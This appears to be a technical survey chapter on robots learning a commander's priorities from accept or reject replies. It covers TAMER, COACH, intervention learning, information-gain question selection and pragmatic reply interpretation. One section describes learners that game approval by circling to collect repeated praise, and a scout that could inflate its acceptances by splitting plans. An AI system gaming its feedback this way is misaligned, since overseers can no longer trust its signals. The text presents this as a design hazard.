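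In the running example, the devices-first commander scores the direct route at 0.21, the short detour at 0.59 and the full detour at 0.73. The commander should accept the short detour if the scout has been heading straight for the destination, because it raises the score by 0.38, but reject it once the scout has learned to take the full detour, because it then lowers the score by 0.14. A policy-shaping scout would treat these two replies as cancelling out, although the commander's priorities never changed.

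The dog experiment only partly supports the advantage model. Under that model, repeating earlier behavior has an advantage of about zero, and the same step from a previously good dog should get the worst rating. But the "alright" dogs got the lowest ratings, though not significantly lower than the "good" dogs. Perhaps trainers were punishing a lack of progress. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges under advantage feedback, but the proof assumes that the trainer's feedback equals the advantage exactly, and people's feedback doesn't match it that closely.

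MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. With COACH it learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget old lessons while learning new ones. The trainer, a co-author, knew how both algorithms worked, so this is a demonstration rather than a fair comparison of the two.

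The forgetting happened partly because TAMER treats feedback as an amount. The trainer first used many quick button presses to reward the robot for staying still, and these added up to a large number. When the trainer later praised it for staying still with a single press, the smaller number lowered the predicted approval for staying still, and the robot drove off. This can't happen with accept or reject replies, since every yes counts the same.

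One possible weakness of COACH, raised by Najar and colleagues, is that its updates shrink as the robot becomes more certain of an action. In the standard version, if the robot picks an action 99% of the time, a rejection changes its preference by a fiftieth of what it would if the robot picked the action half the time. The scouts' weight update instead changes the estimate most when a reply contradicts a confident prediction. Najar and colleagues didn't test how much COACH's weakness matters in practice. The TurtleBot avoided it by using a variant of COACH that adjusts the preferences directly.

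### How praise can teach a loop

None of the three methods treats approval as a reward to maximize. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) shows what happens when a learner does.

Participants trained virtual dogs on a board of three by three tiles. The dog was meant to walk from the bottom left corner up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, avoiding the garden on the other four tiles. Participants could respond to each step with a shock (−1), a scolding (−0.5), nothing, praise (+0.5), a biscuit (+1), or any value in between.

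Suppose a trainer praises a dog for every correct step and scolds it for every step into or within the garden. The dog walks up, up and right, earning +1.5. It then takes two steps down, the first into the garden and the second within it, and loses 1.0 in total. Finally it steps left, out of the garden and back to the start, a correct step that earns +0.5. The lap earns +1.0 in total, and the dog can start again. Entering the house ends the round, so a dog that wants as much praise as possible has a reason to keep circling.

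Real trainers gave feedback of this kind. In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 dogs that took one step each, and together the steps covered every possible move. The ratings of 36 people contained at least one loop of moves with a positive total. The average total for the lap above was +1.20. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 more people and two other scales, one with only physical treatment (shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits) and one with only words. Such loops appeared in the ratings of 36 of the 40 people who used the physical scale and 35 of the 40 who used the verbal one.

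These trainers rated isolated steps, so they might have noticed the problem if they had trained a single dog that learned over time. Ho and colleagues tested this with a dog that improved on a fixed schedule whatever the trainer did. Trainers gave less praise as the dog got better. After seven perfect days, praise over a whole lap no longer clearly outweighed punishment, but trainers were still praising the correct steps within it. The advantage model predicts some decline, but it also predicts that praise for a fully learned step falls to zero.

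The last set of experiments used dogs that actually learned. In each of the first two versions, 180 people trained one of six algorithms. Four were designed to maximise reward, and two used the feedback as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted. People taught every type to stay on the path, but were far more successful at getting the evidence-based learners into the house. Those who trained the reward maximisers gave no less praise for the intermediate steps, even as their dogs exploited it. Simulated trainers, by contrast, could teach the task to all six algorithms by rewarding only the final step and punishing mistakes.

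People seem to use praise as a message, and they keep doing so even when the learner wants the praise itself. Similarly, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the message.

The original TAMER is partly protected against loops because it compares only the next available actions. The version in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) adds up predicted approval over future steps, so loops become a risk again. A robot team should never score a scout by how many acceptances it collects, because a scout that maximised acceptances could break one good plan into ten small ones or put off reaching the destination.

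### Learning when a person takes over

TAMER, policy shaping and COACH were published between 2009 and 2017. More recent research often lets the person take control, which is a stronger response than "no".

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses a simulated car in heavy traffic. Every ten steps, or about once a second, the screen shows where the car is heading. If that path looks likely to end in a crash, the person takes over with a gamepad. Each path is in effect a proposal, which the person either accepts by not intervening or rejects by demonstrating something better.

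Each takeover gives the car a pair of actions, the person's and its own. The training adjusts the car so that it becomes more likely to choose the person's action, using the same S-shaped formula as the reply model of the previous section:

probability that the person's action is better = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log π(person's action) − log π(car's action))))

Here π is the probability that the car would choose the action. These probabilities replace the plan scores, so the car needs no features or weights. The training also makes the car imitate the person's driving directly.

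The new idea is to apply the same pair to situations that haven't happened yet. If the person steers left when the car would have gone straight, the method assumes that left would also have been better at the next four points on the predicted path. This lets the car learn about dangerous places without visiting them. The assumption is less reliable farther along the path, and success rates fell when Cai and colleagues extended it much beyond four or five points.

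With a real person supervising, the car trained for 10,000 steps in 12 minutes. The person drove for 2,900 of those steps, or about 290 takeovers if each lasted the full ten steps. On roads it hadn't trained on, the car reached its destination without help 76% of the time. The best rival method reached 46% with 4,900 steps of human driving, and the human expert reached 95%.

The method depends heavily on knowing which action the person rejected. In tests where a trained neural network stood in for the person, the full method succeeded 81% of the time. When Cai and colleagues replaced the car's rejected action with a random one, the success rate fell to 38%. The method learns only from takeovers, so the car learns nothing when the person lets it continue. These tests were all in simulation, and the method assumes that the person always knows the right correction.

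*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) also uses the time before the person steps in. Its data are 876 corrections from an earlier experiment in which 120 people supervised a robot arm moving objects and could stop it at any moment to show it a better path.

Wang and Fitzgerald turn each correction into two kinds of comparison. The first ranks the corrected path above the robot's planned path at each of 30 points along the way. The second ranks each moment before the intervention above the next, assuming that people step in after watching the robot do steadily worse. A neural network learns from these comparisons to score the robot's motion.

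In tests, the comparisons with the corrected path did best at working out where on the table the person wanted the object. The comparisons from before the intervention did better at predicting how soon the person would intervene, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18 in the preliminary runs. A model that combined both kinds of comparison did well on both tests, with no significant loss on people whose corrections it had never seen.

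The preliminary runs also compared neural networks with weighted sums like the scouts'. Using the corrected paths, the weighted sum scored 1.57 and the neural network 0.07, where zero means a perfect match with the true target. This suggests that a weighted sum can be too simple, although the inputs were details of motion such as direction and smoothness, so the result doesn't transfer directly to goals like saving time. The training also relied on knowing the true target of each task. No robot has yet used the learned scores to decide how to move, so it is still unknown whether they would reduce the number of corrections.

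### Few replies or few assumptions

The amounts of feedback below come from very different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | What letting a plan or action stand counts as | What the robot keeps | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' weights | evidence about four goals | four numbers | about 50 replies |
| TAMER | an amount of approval | a function that predicts approval | a few minutes (*Deep TAMER*) |
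| Policy shaping | a label, "right" | a tally for each situation and action | about 3 labels per decision |
| COACH | better than current behaviour | the behaviour itself | under 2 minutes per behaviour |
| Cai and colleagues | nothing | the behaviour itself | about 290 takeovers |
| Wang and Fitzgerald | better than what came next | a function that scores motion | about 530 corrections for training |

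The scouts need so few replies because their designers left only three numbers to learn. The planner can already calculate four features for any plan on any map, and the fourth feature's weight follows from the other three. The team keeps the weights and recalculates the features when it moves to a new map, and has to relearn only the weights when a new commander takes over. A robot that stores behaviour can't so easily separate the commander's wishes from the situations in which it learned them.

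The drawback is that the list of goals has to be right. Suppose the commander also wants the scouts to stay out of sight of a village. No combination of the four weights can express this. If the devices happen to lie near the village, the commander will refuse plans to investigate them, and the scouts will infer that devices don't matter. A robot that predicts approval from camera images could learn to avoid the village without anyone listing that as a goal, but it would need enough refusals near villages to distinguish villages from everything else in the images. Fifty replies are unlikely to be enough.

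The choice therefore depends on when the person has time to teach. A commander can answer a few dozen proposals during a mission, so a short list of goals is more realistic then. A trainer with a simulator can take the controls hundreds of times beforehand, which is enough for a robot to learn driving habits that nobody wrote down.

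## Choosing what to propose and when to ask

If a commander will answer only a few dozen proposals, the robots should propose few plans whose replies they can already guess. They learn more from replies to some plans than to others, and they can estimate how much before they ask.

### How much one reply teaches

Information gain is the amount by which a robot expects one reply to reduce its uncertainty, in bits. A robot that gives one of two commanders probability p has an uncertainty of

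−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when both commanders are equally likely and falls to zero as the robot becomes sure of one of them.

In the running example, a yes to the short detour raises the scout's probability that the commander is devices-first from 0.5 to 0.78, which leaves 0.77 bit of uncertainty. A no lowers it to 0.15, which leaves 0.60 bit. The predicted chance of a yes is 56%, so the average remaining uncertainty is about 0.69 bit and the information gain is about 0.31 bit. The gain would be a full bit only if devices-first commanders always accepted and time-first commanders always refused, and at β = 5 neither type is that consistent.

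The example now includes two more plans. The middle route does equally well on time and devices, with features of (0.65, 0.65, 0.3, 0.2). The gold run collects many bricks but scores 0.1 lower than the direct route on both time and devices, with features of (0.8, 0, 0.3, 0.9). The table assumes that the commander compares each proposal with the direct route.

| Proposal | Average score | Chance of yes, time first | Chance of yes, devices first | Information gain (bits) |
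|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold run | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Middle route | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Short detour | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Full detour | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

The gold run teaches the scout nothing about which commander it has, because it changes time and devices by the same amount and both commanders accept it equally often. (It would be a useful proposal if the scout were also considering a commander who cared mostly about gold.)

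### Questions that are easy to answer

The scout has almost no idea how the commander will answer the gold run, so a robot that simply looked for unpredictable replies would propose it. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, explain what goes wrong by splitting information gain into two parts:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the reply − commander's own uncertainty when replying

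The second part is how unpredictable the reply would be even to someone who knew the priorities. Subtracting it from the first part gives 0.99 − 0.68 = 0.31 bits for the short detour. For the gold run, both parts are about 1 bit because the commander is nearly indifferent too.

An earlier method, volume removal, selects the question expected to rule out the most candidate priorities. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing a person the same plan twice is an optimal question under this method, although the answer reveals nothing about the person's priorities. More realistically, the method might produce a question about whether a robot arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which few people could answer reliably.

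In tests of both methods, people picked the better of two robot motions. Fifteen people used two simulations and 12 watched a real robot arm, each answering 15 questions from each method in every experiment. People found the questions chosen by information gain easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

These results are a good reason to prefer information gain to volume removal, but they don't show whether it is better than proposing the best plan. The method is also only as good as its model of the person, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. If commanders compare proposals with something the robots didn't expect, they may find it hard to answer a question that the model predicts will be easy.

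### A budget of replies

Telling apart seven equally likely sets of priorities takes log₂(7), or about 2.8, bits of information. At 0.31 bit per reply, that would require at least nine replies, or three rounds of the Scout Exploration Game. The scouts received about 48 replies, which looks like far more than they needed.

But the replies contain less information than their number suggests, even after allowing for an inconsistent commander. Questions about the same trade-off overlap, so three separate replies to the short detour would give 0.63 bit in total, less than three times the 0.31 bit from one reply. Replies also become less informative as the scout's estimate becomes more certain. Once the scout assigns a 95% probability to devices coming first, a reply to the full detour gives 0.11 bit, down from 0.49 at the start.

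The scouts' actual problem was also harder than choosing from a list of seven, because their estimate could be any set of four weights that sum to 1. Counting only weights in steps of 10%, there are 286 possible sets. Telling them apart takes 8.2 bits, or at least 27 replies at 0.31 bit each.

Yuan and colleagues found that the scouts' ranking of the goals stopped improving about a quarter of the way through the game, when it was still far from perfect on average. The commander had answered about 12 proposals by then, so the remaining 36 or so replies did little to improve the ranking. The scouts may have been proposing plans when they could already predict the commander's reply, or their model of how the commander replies may have been wrong. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

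### The case for proposing the best plan

In active learning, a learner chooses its own questions, usually the ones with the highest information gain. Yuan and colleagues instead chose to have their scouts propose whatever plan currently looks best, calculated in the same way as the plans the scouts act on.

They argue that the commander also learns about the robots from what they propose. The proposal most informative to the robots is usually one they are very unsure about, so it makes them look unreliable and misrepresents what they believe. Proposing their best plan shows the commander where they have gone wrong. For example, if all three scouts ignore suspicious devices on a mission where bombs matter, the commander can see the mistake and correct it.

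Another argument comes from the rules of the game, which require a scout to carry out an accepted plan. A proposal made purely to learn something can therefore commit the scout to a poor route. The robots in the study by Bıyık and colleagues only showed people options, so a strange question did no harm beyond the time it took to answer.

Proposing the current best plan can slow learning, by an amount that depends on how the commander compares plans. In the example, the scout's current best plan is the middle route, which has the highest average score in the table, 0.57. It scores highest because it is a compromise between what the two possible commanders want, so the scout learns relatively little from the reply about which commander it has. The reply provides 0.20 bit of information, less than half of what the scout would get by proposing the full detour.

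If the commander compares the middle route with the direct route, the scout stops hedging after one reply, because a yes makes the full detour the best plan and a no makes the direct route the best. If the commander instead judges plans against a fixed standard of 0.5, both kinds of commander accept the middle route with probability 0.59. The scout then learns nothing about which kind it has, so the middle route still ranks best and the scout proposes it again. In the real game, newly uncovered tiles would eventually change the plans, but the scout could waste several replies first.

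The conflict mostly disappears when the commander can choose from several plans. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) showed under very general assumptions that the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask about. They measure a question's value by how much it improves the final choice, rather than by how many bits of information it provides. In the example, the best pair to offer is the direct route and the full detour, because it includes each possible commander's favourite. The scout also learns from the choice which commander it has.

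A scout that can make only one proposal could come close to this by stating what it will do if refused, for example "full detour, otherwise the direct route". The reply would then be a choice between two known plans, so the team would not have to guess what the commander compared the proposal with, provided the scout kept to the stated alternative.

### What experiments say about the argument

In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the scouts chose proposals in the same way for all three groups of students, so the study couldn't test whether proposing the best plan was the right choice. The closest test is in *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021), which compares informative questions with "revealing" ones. A revealing question shows two plans that resemble what the robot would do if it started work now and that differ only where the robot is still unsure.

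In simulations with 100 artificial users, a robot learned about as slowly from revealing questions, which show the user what it has learned, as from random ones. It learned quickly from informative questions, but these showed the user no more than random ones did. A robot that chose questions by adding the two aims together learned just as quickly while keeping the user informed. Its questions also became more revealing over time, because it had less left to learn.

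Habibian and colleagues then compared the informative and combined robots in person, in two studies of ten people each. In the first, people rated the two robots' final behaviour about equally, but found the combined robot's questions easier and clearer about what it had learned.

The second study tested whether people could tell when the robot was ready to work alone. In a dish-stacking task, the robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions, and people could stop the questioning at any time. They typically stopped the combined robot after about six questions, but nobody was ever confident enough to stop the informative robot, so they answered all twelve. In another task, the experimenters secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People noticed this with the combined robot, but with the informative one they were unsure about everything, including what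 it had learned correctly.

Yuan and colleagues are probably right that purely informative questions hide what robots believe. That doesn't mean robots should ignore information gain, since the studies found no detectable loss of learning speed in the combined robot. However, the samples were small, and participants chose between two motions of one robot arm. Proposing the best plan also isn't quite the same as asking a revealing question, because a single plan doesn't show what the robot is unsure about. *Asking Smarter Questions*, a 2026 study, tries having the robot name the uncertain feature in words before asking. No published experiment appears to compare best-plan proposals with the most informative ones using accept or reject replies.

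Until there is one, a sensible compromise is to propose the most informative of the nearly best plans. In the example, the scout would propose the full detour, which scores only 0.02 less than the middle route on average and yields more than twice as much information.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

The scouts in Yuan and colleagues' study couldn't have chosen proposals by information gain, because they store only an average for each weight and the calculation also requires a measure of how uncertain each average is. With four weights this is easy to fix, for example by keeping a few hundred possible sets of weights and a probability for each.

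Estimating uncertainty is much harder when a neural network replaces the weighted sum, because the network has thousands of parameters. A common solution is to train several networks separately and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, but this is slow. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead trains one network briefly on a small set of answers and records how its parameters move. It keeps the 200 main directions of movement and tracks uncertainty only along those. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the estimate without reprocessing earlier answers. The robot can then draw 100 plausible networks from this estimate and use them to calculate the information gain of each possible question.

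Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each. The method learned at least as well as four rival methods, and it ran about five times as fast as training separate networks and more than 40 times as fast as the slowest rival. Zhou and Biyik also compared information gain with two other ways of choosing questions. Only information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five methods, so a poorly chosen criterion can be worse than choosing questions at random.

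In the main tests, a computer generated the answers using the same kind of reply model the method assumes. When Zhou and Biyik used answers collected from many people, none of the methods predicted them well. They attribute this to disagreement between the people, which their method can't represent because it assumes a single set of preferences. A robot team with one commander avoids that problem, but it still has to cope with a person whose replies don't follow the model. The method is also more complex than the scouts need for a list of four goals. It would be useful if robots had to learn from camera images what the commander cares about.

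### When to interrupt the commander

Even a good question may not be worth asking. Yuan and colleagues write that their scouts make proposals only when necessary, but the main paper gives no formula for deciding when that is. Bıyık and colleagues give a formula that stops the questions when the burden of answering the best one available exceeds its information gain. The designer must therefore express the commander's time in bits, which is awkward because a bit is valuable only if it changes the plan.

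A better measure is the expected value of information, which *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines as the expected score of the best plan after the reply minus the expected score of the best plan now. The rule is then to ask only if

expected score after asking − expected score now > cost of interrupting

Suppose the scout considers both commanders equally likely. If it acts now, it takes the middle route and expects 0.57. If it proposes the full detour, there are two possible outcomes:

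| Reply | Chance | What the scout then believes | Best plan | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.55 | devices first, 85% | Full detour | 0.675 |
| Reject | 0.45 | time first, 92% | Direct route | 0.653 |

The average is 0.665, so asking improves the expected score by 0.095. Suppose that waiting for the reply lowers the time feature of every plan by 0.05. With an average weight of 0.4 on time, this lowers the expected score by 0.02. The designer subtracts another 0.03 for the commander's attention, which isn't one of the four goals. The total reduction is 0.05, which is less than the 0.095 gain, so the scout should ask.

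If the scout is already 95% sure that devices come first, the same question isn't worth asking, however small the penalty for asking. The scout would take the full detour after either reply, because even a no would leave it 61% sure that devices come first, and the full detour would still be the best plan. The reply carries 0.11 bit of information but can't change what the scout does. With a penalty of 0.05 for asking, the scout should stop asking about the full detour once it is about 72% sure that devices come first.

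The rule looks only one question ahead, a common simplification because the number of possible sequences of questions grows too quickly to check them all. According to *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012), this can miss a pair of questions that is valuable even though neither is valuable alone. For example, one refusal wouldn't change the plan of the scout that is 95% sure, but two would. Asking twice would improve its expected score by about 0.009, which is far below the penalty for asking here but might not be if a wrong plan could get somebody killed. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, describe how to estimate the value of a long series of observations without checking every sequence.

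The calculation above also covers only one choice of route. After one yes to the full detour, a second question of the same kind would be worth only 0.016 for that choice, so the scout shouldn't ask it. If the same estimate will guide five similar choices later in the mission, the second question is worth about 0.08, which is enough to justify asking it. Robots should therefore ask more at the start of a mission, when each answer can improve many later decisions.

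The least certain number in the rule is the penalty for asking the commander. Students who received proposals without explanations took about 80 seconds per round, although this includes answering the experimenters' survey questions. A real commander might answer faster, but would have other work to return to. The penalty should also rise when the commander is busy, partly because overloaded commanders may accept everything, which would make their replies useless as evidence of their priorities.

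## How shared context adds to the meaning of a reply

Every question takes the commander's time, so robots should learn as much as they can from each answer. In the reply models described so far, an answer is only a judgment of one plan. Between people, even a one-word answer usually conveys more, because the listener knows the situation and assumes that the speaker is trying to help.

### How listeners fill in the rest

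People interpret a reply using what the psychologist Herbert Clark called common ground. This is the knowledge that two people share and know they share. Some of it is communal, which means people have it because they belong to the same group. For example, two soldiers who have never met can both rely on their army's doctrine. The rest is personal and comes from what people have seen and done together.

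The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation generally cooperate, which includes giving as much information as the listener needs. A listener can therefore learn from what the speaker could have said but didn't. Yuan and colleagues give the example of someone who says they like warm coffee. Listeners conclude that the speaker doesn't want it hot, because otherwise the speaker would have said "hot". Linguists call such an unstated conclusion an implicature. The inference fails if the speaker doesn't know the word "hot" or isn't trying to be helpful.

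Instructions to robots work the same way. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving. The robot should rule this out, because a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

A yes or no reply allows much less of this kind of reasoning. A commander who says "no" could only have said "yes" instead, and the robot already knew that. Any extra meaning has to come from the situation or from an assumption about why the commander chose that reply.

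### One refusal in three situations

Suppose the scout in the running example proposes the short detour past the half-explored circuit, and the commander refuses. With no other information, the scout's literal update lowers the weight on devices from 0.25 to 0.10. The table shows how one shared fact changes this update. The new feature values are invented, and the scout still compares the detour with the direct route at β = 5.

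| What both sides know | What the "no" probably means | What changes in the calculation | Devices weight after the "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scout's battery is nearly flat | "You won't make it" | The detour's features fall to (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.22 |
| Another scout has just found a device on the direct route | "Deal with that one first" | The direct route's devices feature rises from 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.25 |
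| Another scout has already searched the circuit | "There's nothing left there" | The detour's devices feature falls from 0.7 to 0.1 | 0.23 |

In all three cases, the refusal provides almost no evidence against devices being a priority. The formula is the same as before, and the shared fact enters it through the features of the two plans.

This works only if both the commander and the scout know about the earlier search. If only the commander knows, the scout calculates with the old value of 0.7 and wrongly cuts the devices weight to 0.10. It makes the same mistake if it knows about the search but believes the commander doesn't, because the commander then seems to be turning down a chance to investigate devices. A robot therefore needs to interpret replies using the features as the commander sees them, even when its own figures are more accurate, though it should use its own figures to plan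 its route.

Shared context is easy to establish in the Scout Exploration Game because the commander sees only what the scouts report. A real commander may also have information that no robot has, such as something just heard on the radio.

### Replies chosen to teach

The other source of extra meaning is the commander's reason for replying. A commander who knows that the robots are learning may choose the reply that will teach them the most, which isn't always the reply that judges the plan most accurately. Yuan and colleagues built their scouts to assume this. The scouts' model of the commander is

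probability of a reply ∝ exp(−β₂ × distance²)

where "distance" is how far the scouts' weights would be from the commander's true priorities after a literal update on that reply. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total for all possible replies gives probabilities. The second consistency parameter, β₂, measures how reliably the commander picks the most instructive reply. At β₂ = 0 the commander ignores teaching and picks at random.

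In the running example, a literal "yes" to the short detour moves the scout's estimate of the devices weight from 0.25 to 0.37, and a literal "no" moves it to 0.10. The devices-first commander's true weight is 0.7, so a yes leaves the estimate much closer to it than a no does. With β₂ = 10, a devices-first commander who is teaching says yes with probability 0.97, compared with 0.87 for one who only judges the plan. For a time-first commander, teaching lowers the probability of a yes from 0.25 to 0.07.

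Replies from a teacher are therefore more reliable evidence. If the scout had only these two commanders to choose between, a yes would raise the probability that the commander puts devices first from 0.5 to 0.93, compared with 0.78 if the scout read the reply literally. A no would lower it to 0.03, compared with 0.15 on the literal reading.

To teach this way, the commander has to know that the robots learn from replies, roughly what they currently believe, and how each reply would change those beliefs. The robots' explanations can supply some of this knowledge. The model stops at one level of mutual reasoning, in which the commander reasons about scouts that read replies literally, and the scouts reason about that commander. In principle, each side could keep reasoning about the other's reasoning forever, but Yuan and colleagues judged that people can manage only about one more level.

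### Standing in for the unknown truth

The scouts in the game keep a single estimate of the four weights, so they apply the teaching model as a second correction on top of the literal one. They calculate the literal update for the reply they received, and also the updates they would have made for the replies they didn't receive. They then average all of these, giving more weight to the replies that the commander was more likely to choose, and move further in the direction in which the actual update differs from the average:

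extra change = 2 × β₂ × step size × (actual update − average update)

The true priorities affect this formula only through the average, because they determine how likely each reply was. The scouts don't know the true priorities, so they use the literal estimate instead, which is the set of weights they hold just after the literal update. This is their latest guess, and it already takes the new reply into account.

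The scouts' older estimate, 0.25 for each goal, would be a poor substitute. A commander who wanted the scouts to keep that estimate would have nothing to teach them and would prefer the reply that changed the weights least.

Suppose the commander says yes to the short detour. The literal update raises the devices weight by 0.13 before the weights are corrected to sum to 1. A no would have lowered it by 0.17. If the literal estimate is the target, a yes matches it exactly and a no misses it by a squared distance of 0.13. With β₂ = 10, the commander would choose yes with probability 0.79. The average update to the devices weight is 0.79 × 0.13 − 0.21 × 0.17, or about 0.07, which is 0.06 less than the actual update. With a step size of 0.1, the formula adds twice the unrounded difference, about 0.13, to the weight.

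| | Time | Devices | Exploring | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Yes, literal reading | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Yes, pragmatic reading | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| No, literal reading | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| No, pragmatic reading | 0.47 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The same yes now raises the devices weight to 0.49 instead of 0.37. A single no would push it below zero, so the scout sets it to zero and ignores devices until later replies raise the weight again.

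With one proposal and two possible replies, the extra correction always points the same way as the literal one. The pragmatic scout does what a literal scout with a step nearly twice as large would do, so a mistaken click also does nearly twice the damage. (There is more room for new information when the commander answers three scouts at once, because there are then eight combinations of replies to choose from.)

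The literal estimate also has an odd effect as a stand-in. One would expect scouts to learn more from a more reliable teacher, but the gain peaks and then disappears:

| β₂ | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices weight after a yes | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

At β₂ = 50, the scout predicts with certainty that a commander with the stand-in priorities would have said yes, so it learns nothing extra from the yes. Anyone who reuses the method has to tune β₂ to the step size and the proposals, rather than setting it high just because the commander is a good teacher.

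### Tests with helpful teachers

The scouts' method comes from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which tested it mostly with computer programs as teachers. In each round, the teacher receives 20 random examples and picks the one that should bring the learner closest to the right answer. A naive learner uses only the chosen example, while a teacher-aware learner also compares it with the examples the teacher passed over.

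The tasks included fitting lines to data, classifying images, simplifying equations and learning which squares of an eight-by-eight map were valuable. A helpful teacher's examples gave the naive learner only a limited advantage over random ones. The teacher-aware learner did much better than all the alternatives, even when it compared the chosen example with just one rejected example. In most tasks it converged within 2,000 rounds, while the naive learner was still far from the answer.

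The 2021 paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress per example as a naive one. The main condition is that the example the teacher chooses is better for the learner than the teacher's second choice. Accounting for how the teacher chooses seems to matter more than whether the teacher is helpful. When the teacher deliberately picked the least helpful examples, a learner that accounted for this still improved steadily, while the naive learner barely improved.

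One weakness of these comparisons is that every learner used the same step size, 0.001. With β₂ around 10,000, the formula weights the comparison with rejected examples about 20 times as heavily as the literal correction, so the teacher-aware learner could move much further per example. A naive learner with a larger step might have closed part of the gap.

In a smaller test with people, twenty university students taught learners which tiles of a five-by-five map were good, bad or neutral. In each round the program drew arrows on ten random tiles, and the student picked the most helpful one. Each student taught both kinds of learner, in random order, on the same five maps, and could see the learner's current estimate throughout. The teacher-aware learner ended up closer to the true values and collected more reward on every map. It learned less from the students than from the computer teacher,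 which is unsurprising because it modeled the students as following the computer teacher's selection rule.

Yuan and colleagues then replaced the students with a program that picked arrows at random. The teacher-aware learner lost its whole advantage, and its results varied much more from run to run, because it treated random choices as meaningful. This suggests that larger steps don't explain all of its success with the students.

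These students could convey far more than a commander can, because choosing one arrow out of ten carries up to 3.3 bits, while a yes or no carries at most one. They were also told to be helpful. Yuan and colleagues describe the results of their 2022 game study as verifying their model, but all three groups of students played with pragmatic scouts, so there was no literal version to compare them with. The benefit of the pragmatic update for accept or reject replies is still untested.

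### When the person isn't teaching

A commander under pressure may just judge each plan without trying to teach the robots. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to interpret a teacher literally or to interpret someone who isn't teaching as if they were.

They illustrate the problem with a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and has to learn from a person's route whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either surface, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show this. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, lowers the probability to one third. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to zero because a teacher would have crossed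 the grass if it were allowed. If the person wasn't teaching, the pragmatic robot may now be certain that grass is forbidden when it is allowed. The literal robot typically errs by learning too little from a teacher, which it can correct with more evidence.

Milli and Dragan prove that this holds for any task in which the person and robot share the same goal. The proof takes three steps:

1. A teacher does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher.
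2. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a person who isn't teaching, because teaching means choosing actions that help a literal robot.
3. A person who isn't teaching does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is the best partner for that person.

A literal robot working with someone who is teaching never does worse than a pragmatic robot working with someone who isn't. The proof assumes that the robot responds perfectly to its model of the person and that teaching never backfires. The scouts keep a single running estimate, which doesn't meet the first condition, so the proof is only a guide to what they should do.

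Milli and Dragan then tested the claim on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each person moved across a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour could be safe or deduct two points. Half played only for their own points. The other half knew that a learner would see their route and then play on another grid, and that they would also earn the learner's points. Many in the second group took detours to cross several safe colours, or looped over safe tiles more than once.

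As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. It was less expected that the literal robot would also learn slightly better than the pragmatic robot from people who were trying to teach, although this difference wasn't statistically significant.

Part of the reason seems to be that people vary. The teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people who had a reason to teach. In simulations where the other 30% didn't teach, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways too.

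Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of the person, one that mixed teaching with ordinary play. It predicted people's moves far better, but the robot's inferences were no more accurate. They use a constructed example to show that a model can be better at predicting actions but worse for inferring goals. In the example, one action is equally common under two goals, so a robot with an accurate model can't infer anything about the goal from that action. A robot with a cruder model that links the action to the second goal guesses correctly more often, because that goal is more common than the robot assumed.

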